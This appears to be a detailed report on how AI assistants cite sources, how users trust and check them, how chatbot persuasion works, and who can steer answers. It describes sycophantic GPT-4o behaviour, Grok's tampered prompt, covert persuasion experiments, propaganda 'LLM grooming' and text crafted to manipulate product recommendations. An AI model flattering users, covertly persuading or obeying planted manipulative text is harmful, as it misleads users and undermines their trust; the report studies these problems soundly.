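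The share of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11%. The researchers couldn't download pages from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5%. Weather searches are another problem because a forecast page may have changed by the time the researchers downloaded it. In the category with most of the weather searches, only 48% of claims appeared to have support, compared with 95% in health.

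Trending searches are also not typical. About half of those in the sample were about sport, so it is a poor guide to everyday questions, such as those about lawn care or lab results.

Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, found much worse results in a test for the New York Times. The test used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. In early 2026, about 91% of the overviews contained the right answer, but the cited sources supported only 67% of the claims. 39% of the overviews contained the right answer and had sources that supported every claim.

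Oumi's check was stricter. Many links in AI Overviews lead to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi compared the claims with those passages alone. Suppose an overview takes two facts from one gardening page, but the link highlights only the sentence with the first. Oumi would count the second fact as unsupported, while Xu and colleagues would find it further down the page. Checking the whole page is the better test of whether a source supports a claim, though Oumi's method is closer to what a reader could confirm at a glance. The difficult questions may also have contributed to the gap.

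The two audits' results are more similar when measured by whole overviews. Xu and colleagues found that 89% of individual claims had support, but only 42% of overviews had full support for every claim. Overviews contained about 13 claims on average. If unsupported claims were spread randomly, only about 22% of overviews would have had none (0.89¹³). The actual figure was higher because unsupported claims tended to cluster in the same overviews.

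Oumi also ran its test in October 2025, before Google moved AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The newer model was right more often, but the share of correct answers that readers couldn't verify from the links rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. A better model may draw more answers from its training and depend less on the pages it cites. If the newer overviews were also longer, the length alone would have made an unsupported claim more likely.

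Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. The first objection probably matters little, since each Gemini model's scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version differ by no more than about three percentage points. The second is fairer, because most searches aren't for the kind of obscure trivia in SimpleQA.

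Other tests have checked only whether the answers are true. NPR and the news-rating company NewsGuard asked about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the credibility of an overview's sources and how faithfully the overview reported them. The cited sites had an average credibility score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. But the first three ordinary results scored slightly higher than the overview's sources, so someone who only opens links near the top would have found sites at least as credible without the overview.

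### Checking citations one at a time

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity using 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of sites where people answer each other's questions on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. An AI judge scored each citation from 1 to 5 for how faithfully the model's sentence reflected the cited page. A middling score could mean that the sentence left out an important qualification.

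Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% scored 1 or 2, which the researchers count as a failure. Most citations gave either full support or none. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% depending on the model.

The 30.6% from Seo and colleagues is closer to a measure of precision, while the 11% for AI Overviews is closer to recall. If a sentence has three links and only one leads to a page that supports it, Seo and colleagues count two failures, whereas Xu and colleagues would count one supported claim. The 30.6% therefore doesn't mean that sources failed to support 30.6% of what the models wrote.

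| Audit | What it counted | What it checked against | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Claims in AI Overviews | All the pages the overview cited | 11% |
| Oumi | Claims in AI Overviews | The passages its links pointed to | 33% |
| Seo and colleagues | Single citations from ten models | The one page cited | 31% |
| EBU | Whole answers about news | Journalists' ratings of sourcing | 31% |

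Seo and colleagues also scored whether each source was suitable for the subject. By their standard, a personal blog is fine for a cooking question but not for a medical one. About 27% of citations failed this test, and the failure rate nearly doubled for most models on subjects such as health, law and money. One citation in five failed on suitability alone, and would have passed an audit that checked only whether the source supported the claim.

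Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. Only 8% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42% misrepresented the source. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30% and 12%. Models from the same company had similar patterns of error, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the search system behind the model.

The researchers could download the pages for only 63% of citations. Forums often blocked the downloads, so the researchers describe their failure rates as lower bounds. That makes sense for how often sources are unsuitable, since forums are often poor sources for a medical question. It is less clear for how often sources fail to support what the assistant says, because an assistant may summarise a forum post as faithfully as any other page.

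### How far can an AI judge be trusted?

Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. At that rate, nobody could check 98,020 claims by hand, so large audits use an AI judge. The judge compares each claim with the text of the cited pages and labels it, for example as "supported" or "contradicted". Researchers test the judge by having people label a small sample of the same claims.

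In the study by Xu and colleagues, the judge was a version of xAI's Grok. It agreed with the human verdict on 98 of 100 claims. That is impressive, but the sample had 20 claims for each of the five labels, so only 40 of the 100 were claims that the judge had passed as supported. Those passes matter most, because they make up 89% of the data:

**true unsupported share = (share flagged × share of flags that are right) + (share passed × share of passes that are wrong)**

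All 60 flags in the sample were correct. If all the passes were also correct, the true figure would be 11%. If one pass in 20 were wrong, it would be 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.05, or about 15.5%. The judge made two mistakes, both by passing claims too generously. It may only have confused direct support with vague support, which wouldn't change the total, but 40 claims are too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

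The judge also can't check claims it never receives. The model that split the overviews into claims rarely invented one, but it missed about 17% of the facts in the sample that people reviewed. If those facts had weaker support than the rest, the audit would have understated the share of unsupported claims.

Seo and colleagues report agreement using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

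**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Suppose a judge and a person each label 70% of citations "supported". If they labelled at random at that rate, they would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A kappa of 0.8 would mean they agreed on about 92% of citations. The study's kappas, measured against the majority view of three people, ranged from 0.79 to 0.88.

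The judge and the people checking it disagreed on 8% of citations, which couldn't account for a failure rate of 31%. But errors by the judge could distort comparisons between models that are only a few points apart, especially if it makes more mistakes with some models' writing than with others'. The people checked 200 items for each measure, or about 20 per model, which is too few to tell whether it does. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also older and less capable than some of the models it was checking.

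Oumi used its own judge and checked it by hand on 25 correct overviews. Because Oumi sells the technology behind that judge, a larger, independent check would have made its results more convincing.

### Pages that assistants use but don't cite

An assistant can also take information from a page without crediting it. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) measured the attribution gap, which is the number of relevant websites a search-enabled model visits minus the number it cites. For example, if an assistant reads ten relevant gardening sites and cites three, the gap is seven. There was a gap in 61% of answers.

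A gap of zero between the pages a model visits and the pages it cites isn't always a good sign. Gemini provided no citations in 92% of its answers, but it often had no gap because it usually answered without visiting any website. GPT-4o's visits and citations matched almost perfectly, probably because its logs showed only the pages it cited. A company can therefore eliminate the measured gap by disclosing fewer of the pages its model visits.

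Most pages that an assistant retrieves but doesn't cite probably don't contribute to its answer, but Amani and colleagues' newer findings suggest that some do, since a sizeable share of claims were supported only by such pages. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) likewise warns against treating the displayed citations as a complete record of what a system retrieved.

Uncited pages also complicate the audits of support. When no cited page mentions a claim, the model may have made it up, drawn it from training data or taken it from a page it didn't cite. Oumi acknowledges that it can't know everything Google gives Gemini to write an overview. In any of these cases, readers can't check the claim from the links. If the claim came from an uncited page, that page's publisher also loses a citation and perhaps a visit.

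Assistants also cite pages they don't appear to use. When asked why the Gulf of Mexico had a new name, Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three in its answer. The others included pieces on first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. The list looks thorough, but counting these citations would overstate how often assistants draw on VRT.

To find out whether a page shaped an answer, a researcher would have to remove the page and ask again. Anyone who runs their own search system can do this. Publishers could try something similar once Google lets them withhold single pages from its AI features in the UK. They would need to repeat each question many times, because answers vary between attempts. If the answer stayed the same, the model might still have found the fact on another site or learned it in training.

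## Do people check the sources, and do the answers change their beliefs?

People check few of the sources in AI answers, though links make them trust the answers slightly more. How much the answers change beliefs depends on the situation. A chatbot instructed to argue for a policy can shift opinions a good deal in one conversation, while similar arguments inserted during everyday use have almost no effect. When people use chatbots to look up facts, they learn about as much as they would from a search engine.

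### How many users say they click?

In the Digital News Report 2026, 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click through from AI chatbots to news sources, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. The 4% is easy to misread as a share of chatbot users. The summary of The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts it next to a figure for "active users", although the article gives the correct base further down.

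The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, according to the Reuters Institute. So about 44% of these users (4 ÷ 9) say they always or often click. Because both numbers are rounded, the share could be from 37% to 53%.

The share of news users who regularly click through is no higher for social media when calculated the same way. Across the full survey, 54% got news from social media and video networks, so the 17% who regularly click through from social media would be a little under a third of its news users. This comparison is rough because the 54% covers more markets than the 17% and includes video networks.

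Observed click rates are far below 44%. In household browsing records, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions included visits to outside websites. In Pew's study, people clicked a link inside an AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

Part of the gap probably comes from exaggeration, since people tend to overstate habits that sound responsible. "Often" also has no fixed meaning, and someone who opens a source for one news answer in five might choose it. The survey question was about news and went to people unusually interested in it, whereas the browsing records include requests for cover letters and birthday poems, which have no source to open.

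The survey also counts people, while click rates are based on sessions or page visits. The difference is large in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), which had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and recorded when they moved the mouse over a citation to see its address. Participants did this for only 9.8% of the answers that had citations (193 of 1,976), but 42% of the people who were shown citations did it at least once. Those who did averaged 2.3 answers out of ten. These figures overstate how often people check sources, because someone can see the address without reading the page.

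Chatbot users who click through to sources are more likely to do so out of doubt than users of other platforms. The Decoder reports that 44% click to verify the news and 43% to check the source, well above the shares for search and social media. They are less likely to click for more detail, at 51%, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Doubt may have led them to check, or what they saw may have lowered their ratings.

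### Who trusts the answers?

Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of everyone surveyed. (It is a coincidence that this matches the share of users who say they click.)

The Reuters Institute found that trust and use go together more closely for chatbots than for social media, where people often come across news without looking for it. Using chatbots may build trust, but people who already trust them are also more likely to start using them, and the survey can't separate the two effects.

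### Do citations raise trust even when they are wrong?

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Each answer had the same wording for everyone, but only some people saw it with links. Participants rated its accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on 7-point scales, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

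Links raised the average by 0.09 points, a very small effect on a scale from 1 to 7. Answers with an invalid link scored 0.02 points lower than answers whose links were all valid, a difference that could easily be chance.

Li and Aral replaced only one link in an answer, usually with a broken one, so participants had to click that link to discover the problem. People who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer, but the researchers found no sign that they noticed the bad ones. The result therefore doesn't show that people knowingly accept bad sources.

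Warnings had a larger effect than links. When the researchers coloured passages to show where other web pages supported or contradicted the answer, trust fell by 0.16 points on average. That average includes answers with only the doubtful passages marked, which people trusted 0.34 points less than answers with both kinds marked.

Ding and colleagues made the bad citations easier to spot. Their participants asked their own questions and got answers from GPT-4 with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw only random citations, taken from a search for someone else's question. Citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a 10-point scale, but random ones raised it by 0.27 points less.

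The researchers conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the evidence is weak. The remaining gain of about 0.13 points is probably small enough to be due to chance. The analysis also treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

People rated their trust in answers without citations at 7.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.1 for answers with one citation and 8.2 for those with five, so most of the trust came from something other than the links.

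### Can people tell when an assistant is unreliable?

People who don't check sources can still learn to distrust an assistant if they find out later that it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, so it was always right for some people and always wrong for others.

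| | Followed an assistant that was always right | Followed an assistant that was always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people couldn't tell the two assistants apart. In another of the experiments, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

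The questions made it hard to notice the assistant's mistakes. A separate group of students got 47% of them right when the researchers tested them, about the same as guessing. An experienced gardener would probably spot bad advice about weeds sooner. But people often ask about things they don't know, and feedback can be slow or never arrive. Someone who puts vinegar on their lawn will soon see what it does to the grass, but they may never discover that an answer about the history of a war was wrong.

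### What persuasion experiments measure

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest study of political persuasion by chatbots. It involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each model was instructed to persuade people of a particular position, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most advanced models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

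Facts persuaded people more than psychological techniques did. Models told to provide information and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments around elections in the US, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). A chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the US, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points out of 100, and about a third of that shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The effect was smaller than in the UK study, perhaps because most of the 2,306 American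 participants already had firm views about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

Participants in the election study knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In both studies, the researchers chose the subject, told the model which side to take and recruited people to discuss it. The results show how much a persuasive conversation changes opinions, but not how often such conversations happen or what effect a model has when nobody has told it to persuade.

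If a persuasive conversation moves a person's opinion by 10 points, but only 5 in every 100 users have one, the average opinion among all users moves by half a point.

### Persuasion in everyday use

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant and recruited 3,160 people to use it. They told the assistant to argue against some participants' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in conversation. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these people had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

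Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), barely distinguishable from no effect. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, hidden persuasion would have changed the vote by about one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive assistant had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then put economic news and suggested topics on everyone's home page, which helped raise the share to 60% by the end.

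Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference, though. If the 40% who never saw a mention didn't change their views at all, the others moved by about 0.057 standard deviations on average (0.034 ÷ 0.6), still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A few passing remarks seem to persuade people much less than a conversation devoted to the subject.

A slanted assistant could have more influence when people ask about a subject directly. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that presented it favourably to some and in a balanced way to others. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

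Slanted AI summaries in search results can also shift attitudes without any conversation. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four disputed health issues, with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or none. The summaries moved attitudes toward the side they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They had less effect on what people said they would do, and summaries that stressed benefits didn't measurably change support for related policies.

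| What people saw | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | Velez and colleagues |
| A one-sided AI summary on a search page | 0.25–0.27 | Xu, Dash and colleagues |
| A slanted assistant in an assigned discussion | 0.17 | Velez and colleagues |
| An assistant that slipped in arguments over eight weeks | 0.03 | Velez and colleagues |

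The subjects and survey questions differed, so the table gives only a rough ranking. The search experiment measured attitudes right after people read a page chosen for them, and its summaries were deliberately one-sided. A balanced summary would probably shift the average attitude less.

In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document work made up 89.5% of users' messages in political conversations. Long arguments are therefore probably uncommon, but slanted answers to the many requests for information could still influence people.

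### What people learn from ordinary questions

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to everyday fact-finding. They asked 1,147 people in the UK to research two of four subjects, including immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. The chatbot group took about 18 minutes and the search group about 20.

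In a second experiment with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support the user's existing beliefs made no detectable difference. This is surprising because the persuasion studies found large effects. One likely reason is that participants in this experiment had facts to look up and asked their own questions. The persuasion studies also measured opinions of policies rather than beliefs about facts, and a person can change their opinion of a policy without changing their mind about any fact.

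The chatbots in these experiments were older models that mostly answered without searching the web, and the search group used search without AI summaries. The results may not apply to a choice between today's ChatGPT and today's Google.

Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* also found little difference between ChatGPT and Google in two US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google. But the ChatGPT users understood the material better than the Google users, which is some evidence that a chatbot can teach people more than a search can.

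Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, according to Velez and colleagues. These were survey experiments too, so they don't show how often people who believe conspiracy theories would choose to have such conversations.

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to answer as a typical supporter of the opposing US party, without giving it a particular argument to make. They told 500 participants to find out what such a person thinks about environmental policy. After a ten-minute conversation, participants' estimates of the other party's views were more accurate by 0.39 points on a 5-point scale. Democrats, whose estimates had been further off, improved more than Republicans.

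Whether an assistant leaves people better informed depends on how its accuracy compares with theirs. For questions with two possible answers, if the assistant's mistakes are unrelated to the user's and the user gives way equally often to right and wrong answers:

**change in accuracy = share of disagreements where the user gives way × (assistant's accuracy − user's accuracy)**

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an assistant that was always right raised people's accuracy in a fact-checking task from 63.3% to 80.0%. Dividing that 16.7-point gain by the original 36.7% error rate suggests that people switched to the assistant's answer in about 45% of disagreements.

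If people who are right 60% of the time give way to an assistant at that rate, one that is right 90% of the time would raise their accuracy to about 74%, and one that is right 40% of the time would lower it to 51%. The same assistant could raise accuracy on some subjects and lower it on others, and people who neither check its sources nor get feedback would have little way of knowing which subjects those are.

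## Who can change what assistants cite and say?

The company that runs an AI assistant can change its answers for everyone within hours by editing its instructions or replacing its model. Outsiders can influence the answers only through the web pages the assistant reads. They have the most success with subjects that few others have written about.

### Changes by the developer

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt (the standing instructions) for the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. Grok's developer, xAI, said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

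For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. One user who got such a reply had asked about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The Register's *Whodunit? 'Unauthorized' change to Grok made it blather on about 'White genocide'* (2025) reported that users noticed the same day. The remarks were easier to notice because Grok's replies on X are public and the remarks had nothing to do with the questions.

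xAI reversed the change and said that it had bypassed the company's code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts, IT-Online reported. Outsiders can now look for suspicious instructions, provided the published prompt is the one in use, but they can't see changes to the model's training this way.

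OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the model through training. The company began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The new model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by April 27. The company changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

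Some people therefore had the flawed model for up to five days. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day that July. Even at half that rate, users would have got several billion answers before the old model was back.

OpenAI thinks several changes combined to make ChatGPT sycophantic, although each had looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in OpenAI's tests before release, and people who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It didn't announce the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. OpenAI rolled the update back after widespread complaints from users, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains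 what went wrong* (2025).

In 2026, marketing companies recorded several sudden changes in ChatGPT's citations. The number of sources per answer fell around the release of GPT-5.3 on March 4, according to Promptwatch's *ChatGPT Citation Drop After GPT-5.3*. Promptwatch counted only answers that used web search, so less frequent searching can't explain the fall. seoClarity found the same drop across five countries, followed by a rebound in May.

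Another change came on August 8. Searchable, an AI-search marketing company, compared answers to the same prompts before and after that date. The number of pages ChatGPT listed as consulted rose from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer, and citations in the text rose from 0.49 to 0.82. Searchable acknowledges that ChatGPT may have been showing more of its research rather than doing more of it.

Even the date of the change is uncertain. Promptwatch found that searches restricted to a single website jumped that day from 0.37% to 16.8% of ChatGPT's queries. DEJAN, which also tracks these queries, found no change in its sample of almost 200,000. DEJAN suspects that the two companies' prompts differed in style and so triggered different kinds of search.

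### Posts by members of the public

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 17,211 citations from six Chinese and four Western assistants in March 2026. Three of the Chinese assistants cited their parent companies' websites far more often than other assistants did. The last column below is calculated from the study's ratios.

| Assistant (parent company) | Citations to the parent's own sites | Same sites' share on other assistants |
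|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 25.9% | 1.9% |
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 24.4% | 1.8% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 14.2% | 2.3% |

A fifth of Wenxin's citations went to Baijiahao, a publishing site run by its owner, Baidu. None of the other nine assistants cited Baijiahao. This doesn't prove that companies deliberately favour their own sites, because Baidu can easily index Baijiahao, while competitors may have trouble getting access to it. Either way, a company that owns both a large website and an assistant can decide what gets published and what gets cited.

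Many of the sites that assistants cite let ordinary people post. Researchers tested how readily such posts become citations by publishing articles on public websites and monitoring the answers of ten assistants. Within a week, eight of them had cited an article about a concept the researchers had invented.

Existing coverage of a subject seems to make it much harder to change what assistants cite and say. Once an assistant had cited one of the articles about the invented concept, it cited them in 63% of its answers from then on, and 32% of answers repeated their distinctive details. For an opinion on a subject that people had already written about, the figures were 19% and 3.5%. The subjects differed in other ways, so the amount of existing coverage may not explain the whole difference. For an invented product, which also had no earlier coverage, 36% of later answers cited the articles, but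 only 5% repeated their distinctive claims.

The subject that was easiest to influence didn't exist, so nobody would normally ask about it. To reach many people, someone would also have to get them to ask about it, or choose a real subject with little coverage, such as a small company or a little-known local politician. The researchers don't claim that outsiders can reliably change any answer.

Removing false information may take longer than adding it. The researchers deleted all the articles after eleven days, and at least one assistant was still citing them when the study ended four days later.

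### Have Russian propaganda networks influenced chatbots?

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported an earlier warning from a campaign group, the American Sunlight Project, that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. The American Sunlight Project calls this "LLM grooming", which means publishing articles so that a model will absorb them in training or find them when it searches.

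In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots and reported that they repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit of four chatbots that April, found that only 21 of 416 answers (5%) to questions based on Kremlin disinformation supported the false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), four of which also supported the false claim.

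The two tests used different questions and different standards. The audit criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. It still put five of NewsGuard's questions to the chatbots, 32 times each, and 14 of the 160 answers (9%) cited a Pravda site.

Nearly all the other citations came from questions the researchers had written to match very specific Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. Questions about widely debunked claims produced few or no citations. The researchers attributed the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and concluded that successful grooming was unlikely.

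This is good evidence that the network hadn't broadly changed chatbots' answers. It is weaker evidence that nobody was trying to influence them, because a propagandist could look for data voids and fill them, as Maristany de las Casas (2025) warns in *Talking points*. The audit also used only 13 questions, so another 13 could have given quite a different result.

The strongest recent evidence that propaganda reaches assistants' answers comes from the British think tank Demos, as reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). Demos asked models from five companies, in three languages, about 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation under EU and US sanctions. One claim was that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers' bodies in meat products.

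All five models cited the organisation favourably at least once. About 17% of answers endorsed its claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 31% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims.

The 17% isn't directly comparable with the audit's 5%, because Demos also counted answers that treated propaganda as one side of a debate. About ten more answers in the audit cited Pravda sites among "conflicting reports". Including them would raise the audit's figure to between 7% and 8%.

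OpenAI objected that Demos had used a now-retired model and had reached it through OpenAI's developer interface rather than ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw model Demos tested from its finished product. Both objections are fair, since a consumer assistant has extra instructions and often a better model. They don't apply to a separate study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which tested chatbots by name. In that study, nearly one in five answers about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. But an answer can cite a state outlet just to report what the Kremlin says.

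The tests show that chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda when someone asks about a specific false story. None measured how often people ask such questions, so they can't show how many users have received propaganda this way.

Propaganda can also reach assistants through Wikipedia, one of the sources they cite most. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles. If an assistant repeats a claim from one of these articles, the reader sees a citation to Wikipedia rather than the Pravda site.

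### Competing openly for citations

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or changing web pages so that AI assistants cite or mention them more. A weedkiller company might add test results to its product page, or try to get its product into gardening websites' buying guides. The practice grew out of search engine optimisation, which aims to make pages rank higher in ordinary search results.

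GEO companies often promise gains of "up to 40%". *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a review of 45 studies, traces the figure to the paper that gave the practice its name. In that paper's experiment, GPT-3.5 answered a question using the top five Google results, one of which had been rewritten. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer, with text near the start counting for more, from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. This gain applies only to a page that the model has already been given, and the experiment didn't measure visits.

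Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found in *C-SEO Bench* that rewriting a page rarely made a model cite it earlier. They tried nine methods on six kinds of content, including news and shop listings. Only three of the 54 combinations produced a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Putting a page first among those given to the model had a far larger effect than rewriting it. For shop listings, it moved the page up 2.8 places in the order of citations, compared with 0.4 for the best rewriting method. So a good ranking in the underlying search still matters most. The gains from rewriting also shrank as more competitors used the same method, because one page can move up only if another moves down.

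Most experiments start with a fixed set of pages and never test whether the assistant would have found them, as *SAGEO Arena* (2026) points out. When an assistant searches the web, the chance that it cites a page is:

**chance of citation = chance of a search × chance of retrieving the page × chance of citing it once retrieved**

Suppose an assistant always searches when people ask about weeds. It retrieves a gardening site's page 40% of the time and cites it in 25% of those cases, so 10% of answers cite the page. If rewriting the page raises the citation rate to 30% but lowers the retrieval rate to 30%, only 9% of answers cite it. *SAGEO Arena* found this kind of trade-off in a test that included retrieval. Rewriting the main text of pages cut their presence among the top 20 results by about 9% and their citations by 6%, according to Martinez.

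Evidence from real websites is limited. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* reports that one website's total visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to its unchanged pages also rose 3.5-fold. The estimate of the extra growth is promising, but Martinez notes that the study's placebo test, which looked for an effect at times when nothing had changed, found comparable effects too often to rule out chance.

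Which tactics work also depends on the assistant. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) found that brands' own pages made up 39% of the pages ChatGPT cited, compared with 14% for Gemini. A weedkiller company might therefore be able to influence ChatGPT's answers through its own website, but need favourable coverage on other sites to appear in Gemini's.

Some sellers may cheat by writing text designed to manipulate assistants. In one experiment that Martinez reviews, such text raised the rate at which a model recommended a fictional camera from 34% to 59%. The AI products tested have changed since then, so the same text might not work now.

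### Do licensing deals bring more citations?

News publishers with OpenAI deals get more citations from ChatGPT, but most of the advantage probably comes from their being large and well known. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) analysed 129 million citations from June 2026. On ChatGPT, pages from OpenAI's partners averaged 10.2 citations, 48% more than pages from publishers without a deal. Across all seven assistants in the study, the partners' advantage was almost the same, at 46%.

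On ChatGPT, pages from publishers that had signed only with OpenAI got 112% more citations than unlicensed publishers' pages. On other assistants, they got 45% more. This suggests that ChatGPT cited them nearly one and a half times (2.12 / 1.45) as often as their popularity on other assistants would predict. Publishers with Google or Perplexity deals had little or no such advantage.

The deal may have caused the difference, or OpenAI may have signed the publishers that suited ChatGPT's users best. An industry figure told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. In BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?*, OpenAI's partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations, but they also made up seven of the ten most-cited news sites in the whole study. A better test would check whether publishers' citations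 rose more on ChatGPT than elsewhere after they signed.

*Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, found that the Guardian, an OpenAI partner, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers to news questions and 53% of Gemini's. The BBC, which has tried to block AI companies from using its work, appeared in 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews but in fewer ChatGPT answers than GB News, which appeared in 3%. Refusing access may therefore affect citations more than signing a deal does.

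Licensing deals can also change how prominently an assistant shows a source, which citation counts don't measure. In *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate*, Buttle (2025) reports that OpenAI's partners had a clickthrough rate almost seven times that of other publishers, and attributes this to the large feature boxes that ChatGPT gives them.

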